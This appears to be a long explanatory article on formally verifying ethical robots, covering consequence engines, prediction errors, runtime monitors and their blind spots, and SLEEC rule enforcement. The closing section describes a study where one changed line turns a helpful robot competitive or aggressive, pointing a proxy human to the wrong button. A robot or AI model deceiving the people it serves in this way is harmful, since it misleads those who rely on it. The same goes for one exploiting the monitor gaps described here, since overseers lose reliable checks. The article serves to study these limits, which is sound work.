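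An algorithm first builds a model with a transition from every state to every other. It then replaces the transitions that involve a forbidden action with loops that leave the aircraft where it is. The researchers used NuSMV, a general-purpose model checker, to answer six questions about the model. One was whether the aircraft eventually takes off on at least one path. Checking this took about 60 milliseconds with 3 obstacles and 74 milliseconds with 40. No question took longer than 116 milliseconds.

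Unlike AJPF, NuSMV checked a small abstract model, not the program that would fly the aircraft. The questions were also less demanding. Five of the six are about whether some path exists, so a yes to the take-off question shows that the aircraft could take off without doing anything forbidden, not that it will. None of the six is about whether the aircraft avoids forbidden actions, since the algorithm has already removed them from the model.

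Ethan's brake-failure case shows the problem with not ranking forbidden actions. Turning left, turning right and going straight on all risk some damage. If all three are forbidden, the algorithm has the aircraft stand still, which it cannot do without brakes. If some are permissible, whoever labelled the actions has already made the ethical choice. According to Drechsler and Plump, a 2026 follow-up by Ghosh and Smith also considers changing surroundings and several agents.

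Deontic logic can also apply to programs that learn their behaviour by trial and error. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* presents one algorithm that checks whether such a program has the right obligations and another that changes its behaviour to meet them.

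## What does the proof guarantee when the robot's predictions are wrong?

Every proof described so far starts from the predictions, labels or comparisons that the program receives, true or not. AJPF checked the consequence engine against every combination of predicted outcomes, so the proof holds even when a simulation is wrong. But a robot that chooses correctly according to wrong predictions can still harm people.

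Write ĥ(a) for the harm that the robot predicts from action a, h(a) for the harm that a would actually do, and a* for the action it chooses. With a single harm score per action, the two claims are:

Proved: ĥ(a*) ≤ ĥ(b) for every candidate action b

Wanted: h(a*) ≤ h(b) for every action b open to the robot

The wanted claim concerns actual harm, and it covers every action the robot could take, not just those it considers.

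Roboticists call the difference between what a world model predicts and what happens the "reality gap". Many prediction errors are harmless, because an error matters only if it changes which action has the lowest score. Overestimating the harm of every action by the same amount, for example, doesn't change the robot's choice. But if the person at the hole has already seen it, the predicted scores for her are 10, 10, 4 and 10 while the real ones are 0, 0, 4 and 0, so the engine selects the only action that hurts her.

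### A misread destination

The NAO controller built by Bremner and colleagues assumes that a person is heading for the object closest to her line of travel. Suppose the dangerous object A and the safe object B are 1.8 m apart. The person has told the robot to go to B, and she herself wants to go to A. A chair is in her way, so she sets off towards B to get round it. (The scenario and its distances are invented.)

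The robot infers that the person is going to B. It predicts that she will stay about 1.8 m from danger whether the robot goes to A or B. Both distances are above the 1.5 m threshold, so the planner adds no interception points and the robot goes to B. The person then clears the chair, turns and walks up to A.

| Proved property | The robot's information | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The other task was not better for the person | Both tasks keep her above the threshold, so they tie | Yes |
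| The other task was not more obedient, unless it was worse for her | B is where she told the robot to go | Yes |
| The other task was not safer for the robot, unless it was worse for her or less obedient | B is further from danger | Yes |
| The robot selects some task | It selects B | Yes |

The robot repeats its decision about once a second, so it would detect the danger after she turned. That would probably be soon enough in the laboratory, because the proxy human took about 50 seconds to travel a metre. But a real person walking at 1.3 m a second covers more than a metre between two decisions, while the robot covers 4 cm.

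Other assumptions in the world model can cause similar failures. The model assumes that a moving person is always heading for an object, even if she is wandering. It assigns no destination to a person who is standing still, so the robot classes her as safe. If she pauses on her way to A, the robot won't act to protect her. This is presumably also why the robot left for its own objective after intercepting the proxy. A person might wait for the robot to leave and then carry on.

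### If the scores are nearly right

The proof becomes more useful if engineers can show that the predictions are never far out. Suppose every harm score is within ε of the truth, so that ĥ(a) and h(a) never differ by more than ε. The following bound does not come from the papers on these robots, but it takes only one line to derive. For any other candidate action b:

h(a*) ≤ ĥ(a*) + ε ≤ ĥ(b) + ε ≤ h(b) + 2ε

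The proof guarantees that the robot chooses the action with the best predicted score. If each predicted score is within ε of the true score, the robot may overrate the chosen action by up to ε and underrate the best candidate by up to ε. The chosen action is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best candidate.

For example, suppose ε is 1 and the robot predicts 4.0 for one action and 4.1 for another, so it chooses the first. If the real scores are 5.0 and 3.1, its choice is 1.9 worse than the alternative, which is within the bound of 2. It also follows that if the lowest predicted score is more than 2ε below the next lowest, the robot has chosen the best candidate. At the hole, the person's lowest score is 4 and the next lowest is 10, so the choice is right as long as every score is off by less than 3.

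A simulator that is accurate on average can still lead the robot to choose a dangerous action, because the robot picks the action with the lowest predicted harm, and an action whose harm is badly underestimated is likely to have the lowest prediction. Suppose the simulator makes serious errors on 5% of actions, and these errors are independent. With 30 candidate actions, the chance of at least one serious error is about 79%. If one of those errors makes a dangerous action look harmless, the robot may well select that action.

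It can also be difficult to keep ε small, because a small error in the predicted position can produce the largest possible error in the harm score. Suppose a predicted path passes 1 cm from the hole and scores 0. If the real path is 2 cm closer, the person falls and the score should have been 10.

Scores that change gradually avoid this. The safety curve that Vanderelst and Winfield used for their NAO robot changes by at most 0.25 per 10 cm, so a 4 cm error in the predicted distance changes the safety value by at most 0.1. If the robot chooses by that value alone, its chosen action is at most 0.2 less safe than the best candidate. A single score like this is harder to model check than ranked criteria, but it suits this kind of bound much better.

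Even a gradual score would not help when the robot misreads the person's destination. The robot predicted that she would stay 1.8 m from danger, so if she stops 0.5 m from A, the prediction is off by 1.3 m.

### Why strict priorities break the bound

A consequence engine that puts the person first compares the robot's scores only for actions that tie on the person's score. If swerving and braking are in fact equally good for the person, a tiny prediction error can make one of them score higher, and the engine will then choose it without comparing the robot's scores.

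| Action | Person's actual harm | Person's predicted harm | Robot's harm, actual and predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 1.00 | 0.99 | 10 |
| Brake | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0 |

No score is off by more than 0.01, but the first pass keeps only swerving, so the robot destroys itself without benefiting the person. The bound still holds for her because the first pass minimises her score. The robot ends up 10 points worse off, and a smaller error would not help unless it were zero.

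The lower-ranked party could also be a person. Dennis and colleagues note that their engine can treat an individual as a type with one member. A hospital could therefore use the order "patient, visitor, robot". An error of 0.01 in the patient's score could then lead to a serious injury to the visitor.

The engine used only scores of 0, 4 and 10, so any wrong score is off by at least 4. If the simulator wrongly predicts that braking will cause a collision with the person, the filter removes braking as an option, however much damage swerving would do to the robot.

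The NAO's thresholds protect against some prediction errors. Two tasks tie if both are predicted to keep the person more than 1.5 m from the dangerous object, so small errors in comparing them have no effect. Danger begins at 1 m, so the person also stays out of danger as long as the predicted distance is wrong by less than half a metre. In the demonstration with tie-breakers, Bremner and colleagues reduced the threshold and the danger distance by the same amount, so this margin did not change.

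Below the threshold, the robot again compares distances strictly. Suppose one task would leave the person 1.20 m from danger and the robot 0.3 m from it, while another would leave the person 1.19 m away and the robot 1.4 m away. The robot chooses the first task, endangering itself to keep the person one centimetre farther from danger, a difference that may be only measurement error. The thresholds therefore help least in an emergency, when every option is bad. A similar problem occurs at the threshold itself, where the robot prefers 1.51 m to 1.49 m.

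Treating any two close values as equal would create a different problem. Suppose differences of less than 15 cm count as ties, and tasks t1, t2 and t3 leave the person 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 m from danger. Then t1 beats t3, but t2 ties with both. The robot's own safety decides ties, so if t3 is safest for the robot, followed by t2 and then t1, t3 beats t2 and t2 beats t1. No task beats all the others, so the NAO's rule would select nothing.

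A better repair would have the engine's filter keep every action whose predicted harm to the person is within 2ε of the lowest. The action that is really best for her would then always pass the filter. By inequalities like those above, the final choice would be at most 4ε worse for her than that action, and at most 2ε worse for the robot. The designers would need to know ε, and they would have to accept that the robot sometimes protects itself by choosing an action with slightly more predicted harm to the person.

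### A better action that is not on the list

Even when every prediction is exact, the robot chooses the least harmful action only from those on its list, and the proof doesn't rule out a much better action that isn't listed. For example, if the person is too far away to intercept, a shouted warning might save her, but the NAO considers only places to walk to.

Listing every possible action, as the e-puck's grid roughly did, is practical only in a very restricted setting. To improve on their planner's three interception points, Bremner and colleagues suggest Bayesian optimisation, a search method that would use the results of earlier simulations to decide which plan to simulate next. This method needs an overall score for each plan, and they acknowledge that defining one that matches the decision module's reasoning would be difficult. Using this method would therefore reintroduce a single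 score, but only to suggest plans, not to choose between them.

Giving the robot more actions to choose from can make its choice worse if its predictions are imperfect, because each added action is another whose harm it might underestimate and wrongly rank as the lowest. This can't happen if its predictions are exact.

### Harm after the simulation ends

The e-puck's simulation covered ten seconds. Suppose one action causes a collision now, and another keeps the person safe for ten seconds but lets her fall after twelve. The engine scores the first action 4 and the second 0, so it chooses the second. Its predictions for those ten seconds are correct, but they don't include the fall.

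The engine simulates again half a second later, so it will usually predict the fall before it happens. The earlier wrong prediction is harmless if there is still time to prevent the fall, but if the collision was the only way to save her, it is too late.

The further ahead the robot simulates, the fewer candidate actions it has time to test and the less accurate its predictions become. If it misjudges a person's direction by five degrees, its prediction is off by about 6 cm after she has moved 70 cm, and by about 12 cm after 1.4 m.

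### Good choices that rescue nobody

The e-puck sometimes dithered between two proxy humans and saved neither. Exact predictions would not necessarily have prevented this. For example, suppose a robot stands between two people, each three steps away and due to fall after five steps. The engine simulates one step left and one step right, assuming in each case that the robot then stops. A single step reaches nobody, so the engine correctly predicts that both people will fall either way, and both actions score 20. If the robot breaks the ties by alternating between left and right, it is still near the middle when they fall, although it could have saved one of them by continuing left.

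Simulating whole rescues instead of single steps prevents this under certain conditions. The predictions must be exact, the simulation must run until the rescue is over, and the robot must always be able to continue the rescue it has started. Saving the person on the left then scores 10, because the other one falls. At the next decision, continuing still scores 10, so the engine will only switch to something that scores 10 or less. The lowest score never rises, and the robot saves at least one person. (This argument is not from the papers either.)

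The e-puck did simulate whole journeys, yet it saved at least one of two proxy humans in only about 58% of runs. Winfield's team attributed this to the robot's lack of memory. If the argument above is right, that explanation is incomplete and another condition must also have failed. The engine may have overestimated how quickly the robot could turn round, or its weighted sum may not have distinguished losing one proxy from losing both. The later NAO may break the condition about continuing a rescue, because its planner calculates new interception points at every decision, and these may not include the point the robot is already walking towards.

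To rule out dithering, researchers would have to prove that, as long as nothing unexpected happens, the lowest predicted harm does not rise from one decision to the next.

### Acting for the right reasons

The researchers claim only that the robot acts for the right reasons, because they know their guarantee is conditional. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher and colleagues argue that it matters, not least to the public, whether a robot causes danger deliberately or by accident. They call a robot "innocent" if its beliefs were inaccurate, but say few safeguards could protect us from a "vindictive" one. In *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics*, Fisher (2019) divides trustworthiness into at least two parts: whether the robot works reliably, and whether it is trying to help us. A proof about the robot's choices is mainly evidence that it is trying to help.

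Such a proof also helps after an accident. When the person reaches A, an investigator who trusts the proof can check the predictions rather than the ethical rules. The NAO's log would show that the person approached A after the robot had predicted she would stay 1.8 m away. The engineers would then know to fix the rule for guessing destinations.

Dennis and Fisher propose an architecture that makes this division explicit. Each "evidential reasoner" supplies information about one ethical concern, such as safety or privacy, and an "ethical arbiter" makes the decision. Engineers can verify the arbiter without first establishing that the reasoners are accurate. If they later find good evidence that the reasoners are accurate, they can combine it with the proof to draw a conclusion about actual harm.

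By itself, though, the defence would also excuse a robot with no knowledge of what its actions would do. Suppose someone replaces the consequence engine's simulator with a program that always predicts that nobody will be harmed. Every action scores 0, the engine may choose any of them, and every theorem about it remains true. The belief-based properties that Dennis and colleagues proposed in 2013 have the same weakness. They proposed the safety property □B¬bad and replaced ◇good, "something good eventually happens", with ◇B good, "the agent eventually believes that something good has happened". A robot that falsely believes all is well could satisfy both. The defence is therefore convincing only if there is separate evidence that the robot observes carefully and predicts well.

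### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer attacked program verification long before anyone applied it to ethical robots. In *Program verification* (1988), he argued that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs running on physical machines. Machines are causal systems, he argued, so we can learn how they behave only from experience. He concluded that a completely reliable way of guaranteeing a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

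The article caused an uproar. Rapaport (2012), in *Can Programs Be Verified?*, lists 14 letters about it that its publisher, *Communications of the ACM*, printed in 1989. Ten verification researchers, including Ardis, Basili and Gerhart, signed one of them, *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), in which they called Fetzer's target a "straw man" because their field did not promise absolute guarantees about hardware. Fetzer replied that he was attacking the account given by the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written that deduction from a program's text could in principle reveal all the consequences of running it. He accepted that "relative" verification, which depends on what we know about the machine from experience, can apply to physical systems, but said it is never conclusive.

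Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, describes more moderate replies. Bevier, Smith and Young argued that physical logic gates behave so much like their mathematical counterparts that the objection has little practical importance. They saw verification as a physical science that makes highly accurate predictions. Dobson and Randell thought verification's supporters had oversold it, and that a proof shows only that certain kinds of error are absent.

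Barwise thought that a theorem is about a mathematical model, and that it applies to the world to the extent that the model fits. He called confusing the model with the world the "Fallacy of Identification". He thought that models of computers usually fit well, but that a system's surroundings and users are far harder to model. A good model of a user might have to include her beliefs, desires and physical abilities.

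The NAO's world model crudely assumes that the person believes no object is dangerous, wants to reach one of the objects, and walks in a straight line. The example of the misread destination shows how much depends on these assumptions, even if the robot's processor never makes a mistake.

Those who use the right-reasons defence concede most of Fetzer's point, since they promise nothing about the world outside the program. They still make a claim about a program running on a machine, but engineers have good evidence that processors and interpreters normally work. In the NAO's case, the translation from Python into the model that AJPF checked is more open to doubt. When Bremner and colleagues call their NAO a "formally verified ethical robot", they come close to Barwise's fallacy, because they verified a model of its decision rules. In their 2015 paper, Dennis and colleagues cite Fetzer only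 in a list of references on ways to verify a system, without discussing his argument.

A post titled *Fetzer* on a system-safety mailing list offers a much shorter refutation. Verification compares a program with a specification, and any program provably satisfies a specification that demands nothing, so verification is possible. This is correct, but it also shows that a proof can guarantee very little. The post adds that someone must check the specification too. A specification that mentions only the robot's beliefs is too weak for the robot with the useless simulator.

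Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, argues that Fetzer's objection works only against people who think proofs make testing unnecessary. But he does not think testing is enough either. He compares relying on testing to test-driving a car that runs beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

He also notes that the developers of seL4, a fully verified operating system kernel, still test code that the proof assumes to be correct, configurations that it does not cover, whether the interface is what they intended, speed and timing, and how the kernel works with other software. For the NAO, similar tests would cover the rule that guesses destinations, the distance comparisons, the one-second decision cycle, and the whole robot among people who turn, pause and change their minds. The tests would also let engineers estimate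 ε, which they cannot do from a proof about the decision rules.

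## Can a verified robot allow for prediction errors or detect them?

Besides testing how far off a robot's predictions are, engineers can deal with prediction errors in two ways. They can put a range of probabilities into the world model and prove a result for the worst value in the range. Or they can keep the model simple and have software check, while the robot works, that events still fit it.

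### Planning for the worst value in a range

In this invented example, which uses harm scores from the original consequence engine, a person is walking past a hole and may turn towards it. If the robot carries on with its errand and she turns, she falls, which scores 10. If the robot steps between her and the hole, she is safe if she turns but bumps into the robot if she walks straight on, which scores 4. Engineers know only that the probability p that she turns is between 0.2 and 0.5. The expected harm of an action is its average score over many such encounters.

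| Action | Expected harm | If p = 0.2 | If p = 0.5 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10p | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Step in | 4(1 − p) | 3.2 | 2 | 3.2 |

The worst value of p depends on the action. Carrying on is worst when she is likely to turn, and stepping in is worst when she is unlikely to. A robot that minimises the worst case steps in, and its expected harm is at most 3.2 for every p in the range. A robot with the single estimate p = 0.25 would carry on, because the expected harm would be 2.5, compared with 3 for stepping in. If p were really 0.5, the expected harm of carrying on would be 5.

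Model checkers can do this calculation over many steps with an interval Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process gives a fixed probability for each state an action could lead to. The interval version gives a range, and the calculation uses the worst-case values in those ranges. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows how to check such models against any formula of linear temporal logic, which uses operators such as "always" and "eventually".

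Whether a probability range includes zero can determine whether an event is certain to happen eventually. Suppose a person walking straight on may turn at any second, each time with a probability of at least 0.2. The chance that she is still walking straight on after n seconds is at most 0.8ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so she eventually turns with probability 1. If the range started at 0, she might never turn. The paper calls models with ranges that include zero "unstable" and shows that verifying them becomes similar to solving a game against an opponent.

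The worst case can also be too pessimistic. Suppose the robot meets two such people, carries on past the first and steps in for the second. The worst-case calculation uses p = 0.5 for the first and p = 0.2 for the second, giving a total of 8.2. If both people have the same p, the total is 10p + 4(1 − p), which is never more than 7. The 8.2 figure is still a valid upper limit, but it could make the robot more cautious than necessary.

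### Where the range comes from

Dennis and colleagues assumed a 50% chance in their grid world, but observation is a better source. If engineers watch 100 people and 35 turn, a standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality) puts p between about 0.21 and 0.49 with at least 95% confidence, and they might widen that range to 0.2 to 0.5. The proof then holds only with the same confidence. A model with 100 such ranges could easily contain a few wrong ones. To be 95% confident in all 100 at once, the engineers would need about 225 observations for each range instead of 100.

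If the range is wrong, the guarantee fails, and nothing in this method raises an alarm or triggers a fallback. The robot keeps choosing the action that would be best if the range were right. Suppose the engineers set the range by watching volunteers in a laboratory, but the robot works in a hospital where only 5% of people turn. Stepping in then has an expected harm of 3.8, above the proved limit of 3.2, while carrying on has an expected harm of only 0.5. People may also change their behaviour when a robot starts stepping in front of them.

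The 2026 paper is also meant for models that a program learns from data or by trial and error, and it derives probabilistic guarantees for models learned from samples. This could help with learned world models, because each range is wider when there is less data behind the prediction. But a range can only describe uncertainty about outcomes that are in the model. If nobody in the data climbed over the robot, the model may not include that outcome.

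### One specification for the proof and the monitor

A proof that assumes a constrained environment, like the NAO's, doesn't cover what the robot does if an excluded input occurs. *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) proposed writing the assumptions once and generating two programs from them.

The assumptions are written as a "trace expression", which describes the permitted sequences of events. An event occurs when the agent gains or loses a belief or carries out an action. One generated program is the verification environment, which gives AJPF only the permitted inputs. The other is a runtime monitor, which checks events against the trace expression as they happen and reports an error at the first one that isn't permitted.

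The researchers tested this on a cruise-control agent with four possible beliefs: that it is safe to accelerate, that the car is at the speed limit, that the driver is braking and that the driver is accelerating. They assumed that the driver never brakes and accelerates at once, and accelerates only when it is safe, which reduces the possible combinations of beliefs from 16 to 10. They then used AJPF to prove that, once the car has believed it is safe to accelerate, it will always eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. The assumptions cut the proof from 949 states and almost 19 minutes to 355 states and under 5 minutes. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (2018), a longer article by the same team, reports more states in both cases but a similar reduction.

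The original agent braked in danger even if the driver was accelerating. The researchers changed it so that it no longer overrode the driver. The property is false for this version in the unconstrained environment, because a driver who keeps accelerating in danger can stop the car from ever braking. It is true in the constrained environment, because the assumptions exclude such a driver. The researchers then ran the agent in a motorway simulator, where they could make the car crash by accelerating in unsafe conditions. The monitor logged an error at the moment of the unsafe acceleration.

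The alarm was correct, but the car was already accelerating towards the danger, and the monitor only wrote an error message. Ferrando and colleagues say that if such an alarm occurs during testing, developers should correct the assumption and repeat the proof. After deployment, the system should hand control to a human or a failsafe system, or reassess whether it is safe. They did not build any of these fallbacks, so there is no evidence that one would have prevented the crash. Handing control to the human would not have helped here, because the driver caused the alarm by accelerating.

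An alarm does not always mean danger. Ferrando and colleagues point out that pressing both pedals breaks an assumption but may do no harm. They leave the problem of telling serious violations from harmless ones to later work. Knowing which assumption failed helps, and *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) describes a monitor that lists the violated assumptions for a recovery method to use.

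The monitor can also miss errors. It receives the agent's beliefs, so if a faulty sensor makes the agent believe that the road is clear, the driver can accelerate into an obstacle without breaking any assumption. The two generated programs might also be inconsistent. Read literally, the longer article's formula for the permitted inputs requires the driver to press exactly one pedal at all times, which is presumably a mistake. If the code followed the formula, AJPF would never have checked the case where the driver presses neither pedal, but the monitor would still accept it. The researchers leave it to future work to show that the generated environment matches the trace expression.

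### Monitors derived from physical models

When the NAO misread the person's destination, it was wrong about how she would move. Checking such predictions requires a monitor that works with positions and speeds. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, start with an already proved safe model of a controller and its physical surroundings and derive from it a formula that a computer can quickly evaluate on sensor readings. The derivation is itself a proof, so if the readings satisfy the formula, the safety theorem applies to what the machine has just done.

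Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow. Let m be the tank's capacity, x the amount of water in it and T the longest time between two control decisions. The model allows a flow f into the tank only if

f ≤ (m − x) / T

With a capacity of 100 litres, 98 litres in the tank and 4 seconds between decisions, the highest permitted flow is 0.5 litres a second. ModelPlex produces three monitors, shown here with invented numbers:

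- The controller monitor checks each command before it takes effect. If the software chooses a flow of 0.8, the monitor replaces it with a command that the researchers have proved safe.
- The model monitor compares the result with the prediction. After 2 seconds at 0.5, the tank should hold 99 litres. If it holds 99.6 and the permitted tolerance is smaller than that, the monitor starts a fallback.
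- The prediction monitor checks whether a known amount of error could cause an overflow before the next decision. If the real flow may exceed the chosen flow by 0.2, choosing 0.5 could bring the tank to 100.8 litres, so the fallback takes over. A flow of 0.3 passes.

Monitoring the safety property itself would be simpler, but an alarm that sounds when the tank overflows is too late to be useful. The model monitor has a milder form of this problem because it detects a deviation only after it has happened, which is why there is also a prediction monitor.

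Unlike Ferrando and colleagues, Mitsch and Platzer prove a safety guarantee for the fallback. An unsafe command is harmless if the monitor replaces it before it reaches the valve. A deviation in the physical world is harder to handle because nobody can undo it, so Mitsch and Platzer note that no safety guarantee is possible without a known limit on how far reality can depart from the model.

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, applied the method to a simulated car that follows a planned route. The monitor allows a steering or speed command only if it is known to be safe, and otherwise brakes as hard as possible. The proofs cover the monitor down to its machine code. In the simulations, more aggressive controllers broke the model's assumptions more often, so a faster robot would have to resort to braking more often.

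### Sensor errors and slow drift

A monitor can check only sensor readings, not the true values. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) considers an aircraft that measures another aircraft's speed. The model assumes that this speed is constant, and each reading may be off by up to 0.1. Two readings of the same speed can therefore differ by up to 0.2, so a monitor that compares each reading only with the last one must accept any difference up to 0.2. It may then miss a slow drift. In the paper's example, the speed drifts at the sixth and seventh time steps, but the monitor raises an alarm only at the eighth, when the reading differs from the last one by more than 0.2.

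Over n steps, the hidden deviation can reach 2Δ(n + 1), where Δ is the largest sensor error. If Δ is 0.1, the deviation could reach 2 after nine steps, four times the speed of 0.5 in the example.

An improved monitor tracks the range of constant speeds that could explain all the readings so far. Suppose the readings are 0.45, 0.62 and 0.70. Consecutive readings differ by less than 0.2, so the simple monitor accepts them all. But the first reading means the speed is at most 0.55, and the third means it is at least 0.60. No constant speed fits both, so the improved monitor raises an alarm.

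Even this monitor works only if no reading is off by more than the stated amount. A broken sensor that always reports 0.5 would still pass its checks. Noise also hides some real deviations from the model. When Mitsch and Platzer simulated a water tank with imperfect sensors, 94% of the steps the monitor accepted fitted the model, compared with 100% when the sensors were perfect.

People are harder to monitor than aircraft or water tanks because no physical law keeps them walking in the same direction. A model that requires a person to walk in a straight line will cause an alarm whenever she steps round a chair, but if the model allows her to turn at any moment, almost nothing she does will cause one.

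### When stopping is not safe

Many of these systems have an easy fallback. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), for example, a robot that detects a deviation can stop so that it does not actively run into anything. Stopping works when the danger comes from the robot's own movement. The robot at the hole is supposed to prevent a harm that will happen if it does nothing, so stopping may be its worst option.

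The robot may also be too late to intercept the person by the time an alarm sounds. The NAO walks so slowly that it could protect her only if it were already standing almost in her path.

A robot has to keep a good fallback available before it needs one. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) demonstrates this with a simulated drone that has to fly over an area where it must not land, such as a busy road. The paper compares two versions of the drone's planning software, both with a perfect monitor. One version changed the drone's normal flight so that it could always reach a safe landing place. The other did not, and the drone had to crash-land in the forbidden area when the monitor raised the alarm.

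An ethical robot could do something similar by refusing errands that take it too far from the people it might have to protect. For a robot as slow as the NAO, this could mean hardly ever leaving their side. Bohrer and colleagues observe that a motionless robot is technically safe but useless, so they also proved that their car can always reach its next waypoint. The ethical layers have no comparable proof that a rescue always remains possible.

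### Enforcing social and ethical rules

A monitor can also enforce rules about how a robot should treat people. SLEEC rules, named after the words social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural, have a default response followed by exceptions. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine of them for a care robot that helps patients with diabetes to exercise and keep to a diet. One rule applies when a patient in a training session is not exercising. By default the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. There are three exceptions, in this order:

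1. If she did fewer repetitions than expected, encourage her.
2. If the robot has already encouraged her, ask her on its screen what she wants to do.
3. If the exercises have caused her physical problems, suspend the session and alert a nurse.

The SLEEC@run.time system runs beside the robot's ordinary software. It turns sensor data into conditions such as "the user is not exercising" and evaluates the rules. When a rule applies, the system sends the robot a command to carry out the response, and this command overrides whatever the robot had planned.

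De Sanctis and colleagues tested the system on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, in 750 cases with randomly generated conditions. They simulated the robot's perception and ran the enforcement software on a separate computer. The system produced the expected response in every case. The robot received its orders an average of 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, and the longest delay was 104 milliseconds. Evaluating the rules took less than 2 milliseconds of that time. With much larger artificial rule sets, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it usually stayed below 300 milliseconds for up to about 300 clauses. These delays would be small compared with the NAO's one-second decision cycle.

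They also used the system on ARI, a humanoid robot, but only to demonstrate the exercise rule. This prototype had no time limits, such as the one-minute wait, and the delays they report are not from ARI.

The expected responses in the 750 tests came from the same definition of the rules, so the tests show that the software follows the rules, not that the rules are good. In that definition, an exception applies only if all the exceptions before it also apply. If a patient completes every repetition but injures herself, the first exception is false, so the robot ignores the third and shows her the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that the check for physical problems comes only after encouragement, and say that the robot's ordinary program should deal with severe problems. The mealtime rule has a similar gap. The robot alerts a nurse to a risk of dangerously low blood sugar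 only if the patient is asleep and in the REM stage, while an awake patient at the same risk gets a reminder to eat.

Several rules fall back on alerting a nurse, which is safe only if one is available and comes in time. Under the mealtime rule, for example, the robot alerts a nurse if the patient is asleep and it can't gently wake her within five minutes. The rules react to current conditions and don't simulate what will happen next, so they may also detect a problem later than a consequence engine would.

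SLEEC@run.time can load new rules while the robot is working, which makes mistakes easy to correct, but any earlier analysis then covers only the old rules. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual separation between evidence gathered during development and during operation, because it leaves safety arguments unable to adapt to such changes.

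### Harms that no monitor can express

De Sanctis and colleagues call a situation "ethics-respectful" when it triggers none of the robot's rules, which they assume are complete. They recognise that an incomplete set could let the robot behave unacceptably. For example, none of the nine rules covers a patient who slips and falls at lunch, so no alarm would sound and the situation would count as ethics-respectful. To look for gaps, they interviewed four academic experts who had published on SLEEC methods, but no patients or nurses. One suggestion led to a new rule for patients who complain of tiredness while exercising.

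The other monitors have the same limitation. The cruise-control monitor can refer only to pedals, the speed limit and whether it is safe to accelerate, and ModelPlex can refer only to the variables in its physical model. If a robot follows a patient everywhere in case she walks towards something dangerous, every distance and speed may stay within its limits while she loses her privacy. A monitor can report this loss of privacy only if someone has written a rule for it and found a way for the robot to detect it.

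## Who decides what counts as harm, and can a proof check it?

The researchers who built these robots mostly chose the values themselves. Winfield's team chose to score a fall as 10 and a low-speed collision as 4. Bremner and colleagues gave their NAO robot Asimov's laws only as a test case, and they note that the laws offer no way to choose between two people in danger when the robot can save only one. They consider how to select a robot's ethical rules an open problem.

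Dennis and colleagues developed the unmanned aircraft scenarios with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot, but proposed the general ranking of ethical concerns themselves. They write that the agent can choose its actions, but not its ethical concerns or their order. A proof assumes that order, so it cannot show whether the order is right.

### A ranking printed upside down

In the 2013 aircraft paper, for example, higher numbers mean graver violations, but the code listing for brake failure before take-off ranks the four concerns in the opposite order from the text.

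| Concern | Rank in the text | Rank in the code listing |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to own aircraft | 1 | 4 |
| Collision with airport hardware | 2 | 3 |
| Collision with people | 3 | 2 |
| Collision with a manned aircraft | 4 | 1 |

The agent compares plans by the gravest concern they put at risk, then by the next gravest, and so on.

| Plan | Ranks at risk, using the text | Ranks at risk, using the listing |
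|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 2 and 1 | 4 and 3 |
| Turn right | 3 and 1 | 4 and 2 |
| Continue straight on | 4 | 1 |

The ranks in the text make turning left the best option and going straight on the worst. The ranks in the listing reverse this order, so the aircraft would roll on towards the manned aircraft to avoid damaging itself.

This is probably a misprint. The paper reports that the agent turns left, and Dennis repeats this in her 2023 slides. The listing for another case, in which an aircraft approaches head-on, matches the text. The error may come from the numbering, since a general example earlier in the paper lists concerns from most to least serious, with ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1, whereas the brake-failure case lists them from least to most serious.

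The proofs in the paper cover the head-on case, so they did not test this listing. If the researchers had checked the same kind of property here, it would have required that whenever the selected plan violates a concern, every untried plan violates one at least as grave. The listing ranks hitting a manned aircraft as the mildest violation, so any other violation is at least as grave. Turning left or right risks damage to the agent's own aircraft, which has rank 4. The property is therefore true when the aircraft goes straight on, and AJPF would report success.

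AJPF would find the mistake if the researchers wrote the property from the ranking in the text instead. Hitting a manned aircraft is the gravest concern in that ranking, and turning left avoids it, so going straight on would be a counterexample. A proof can expose a wrong ranking only if the property independently states what the robot should do.

### One changed line

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield deliberately reversed a robot's values. Two NAO robots played a version of the shell game. One stood in for a human and had to walk to one of two buttons without any information about which was correct. The other robot had this information. It could do nothing, or walk or point to either button, and its simulation assumed that the proxy human would go wherever it pointed.

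For each action, the simulation predicted how far each robot would end up from the wrong button, and the safety formula from the earlier NAO layer turned each distance into a value. One line of code determined which value the robot tried to maximise.

| Version | Value to maximise | Proxy heads for the correct button | Proxy heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The proxy's | Does nothing | Points to the correct button |
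| Competitive | The robot's own | Goes there itself and blocks the proxy | Goes to the correct button itself |
| Aggressive | Minus the proxy's | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

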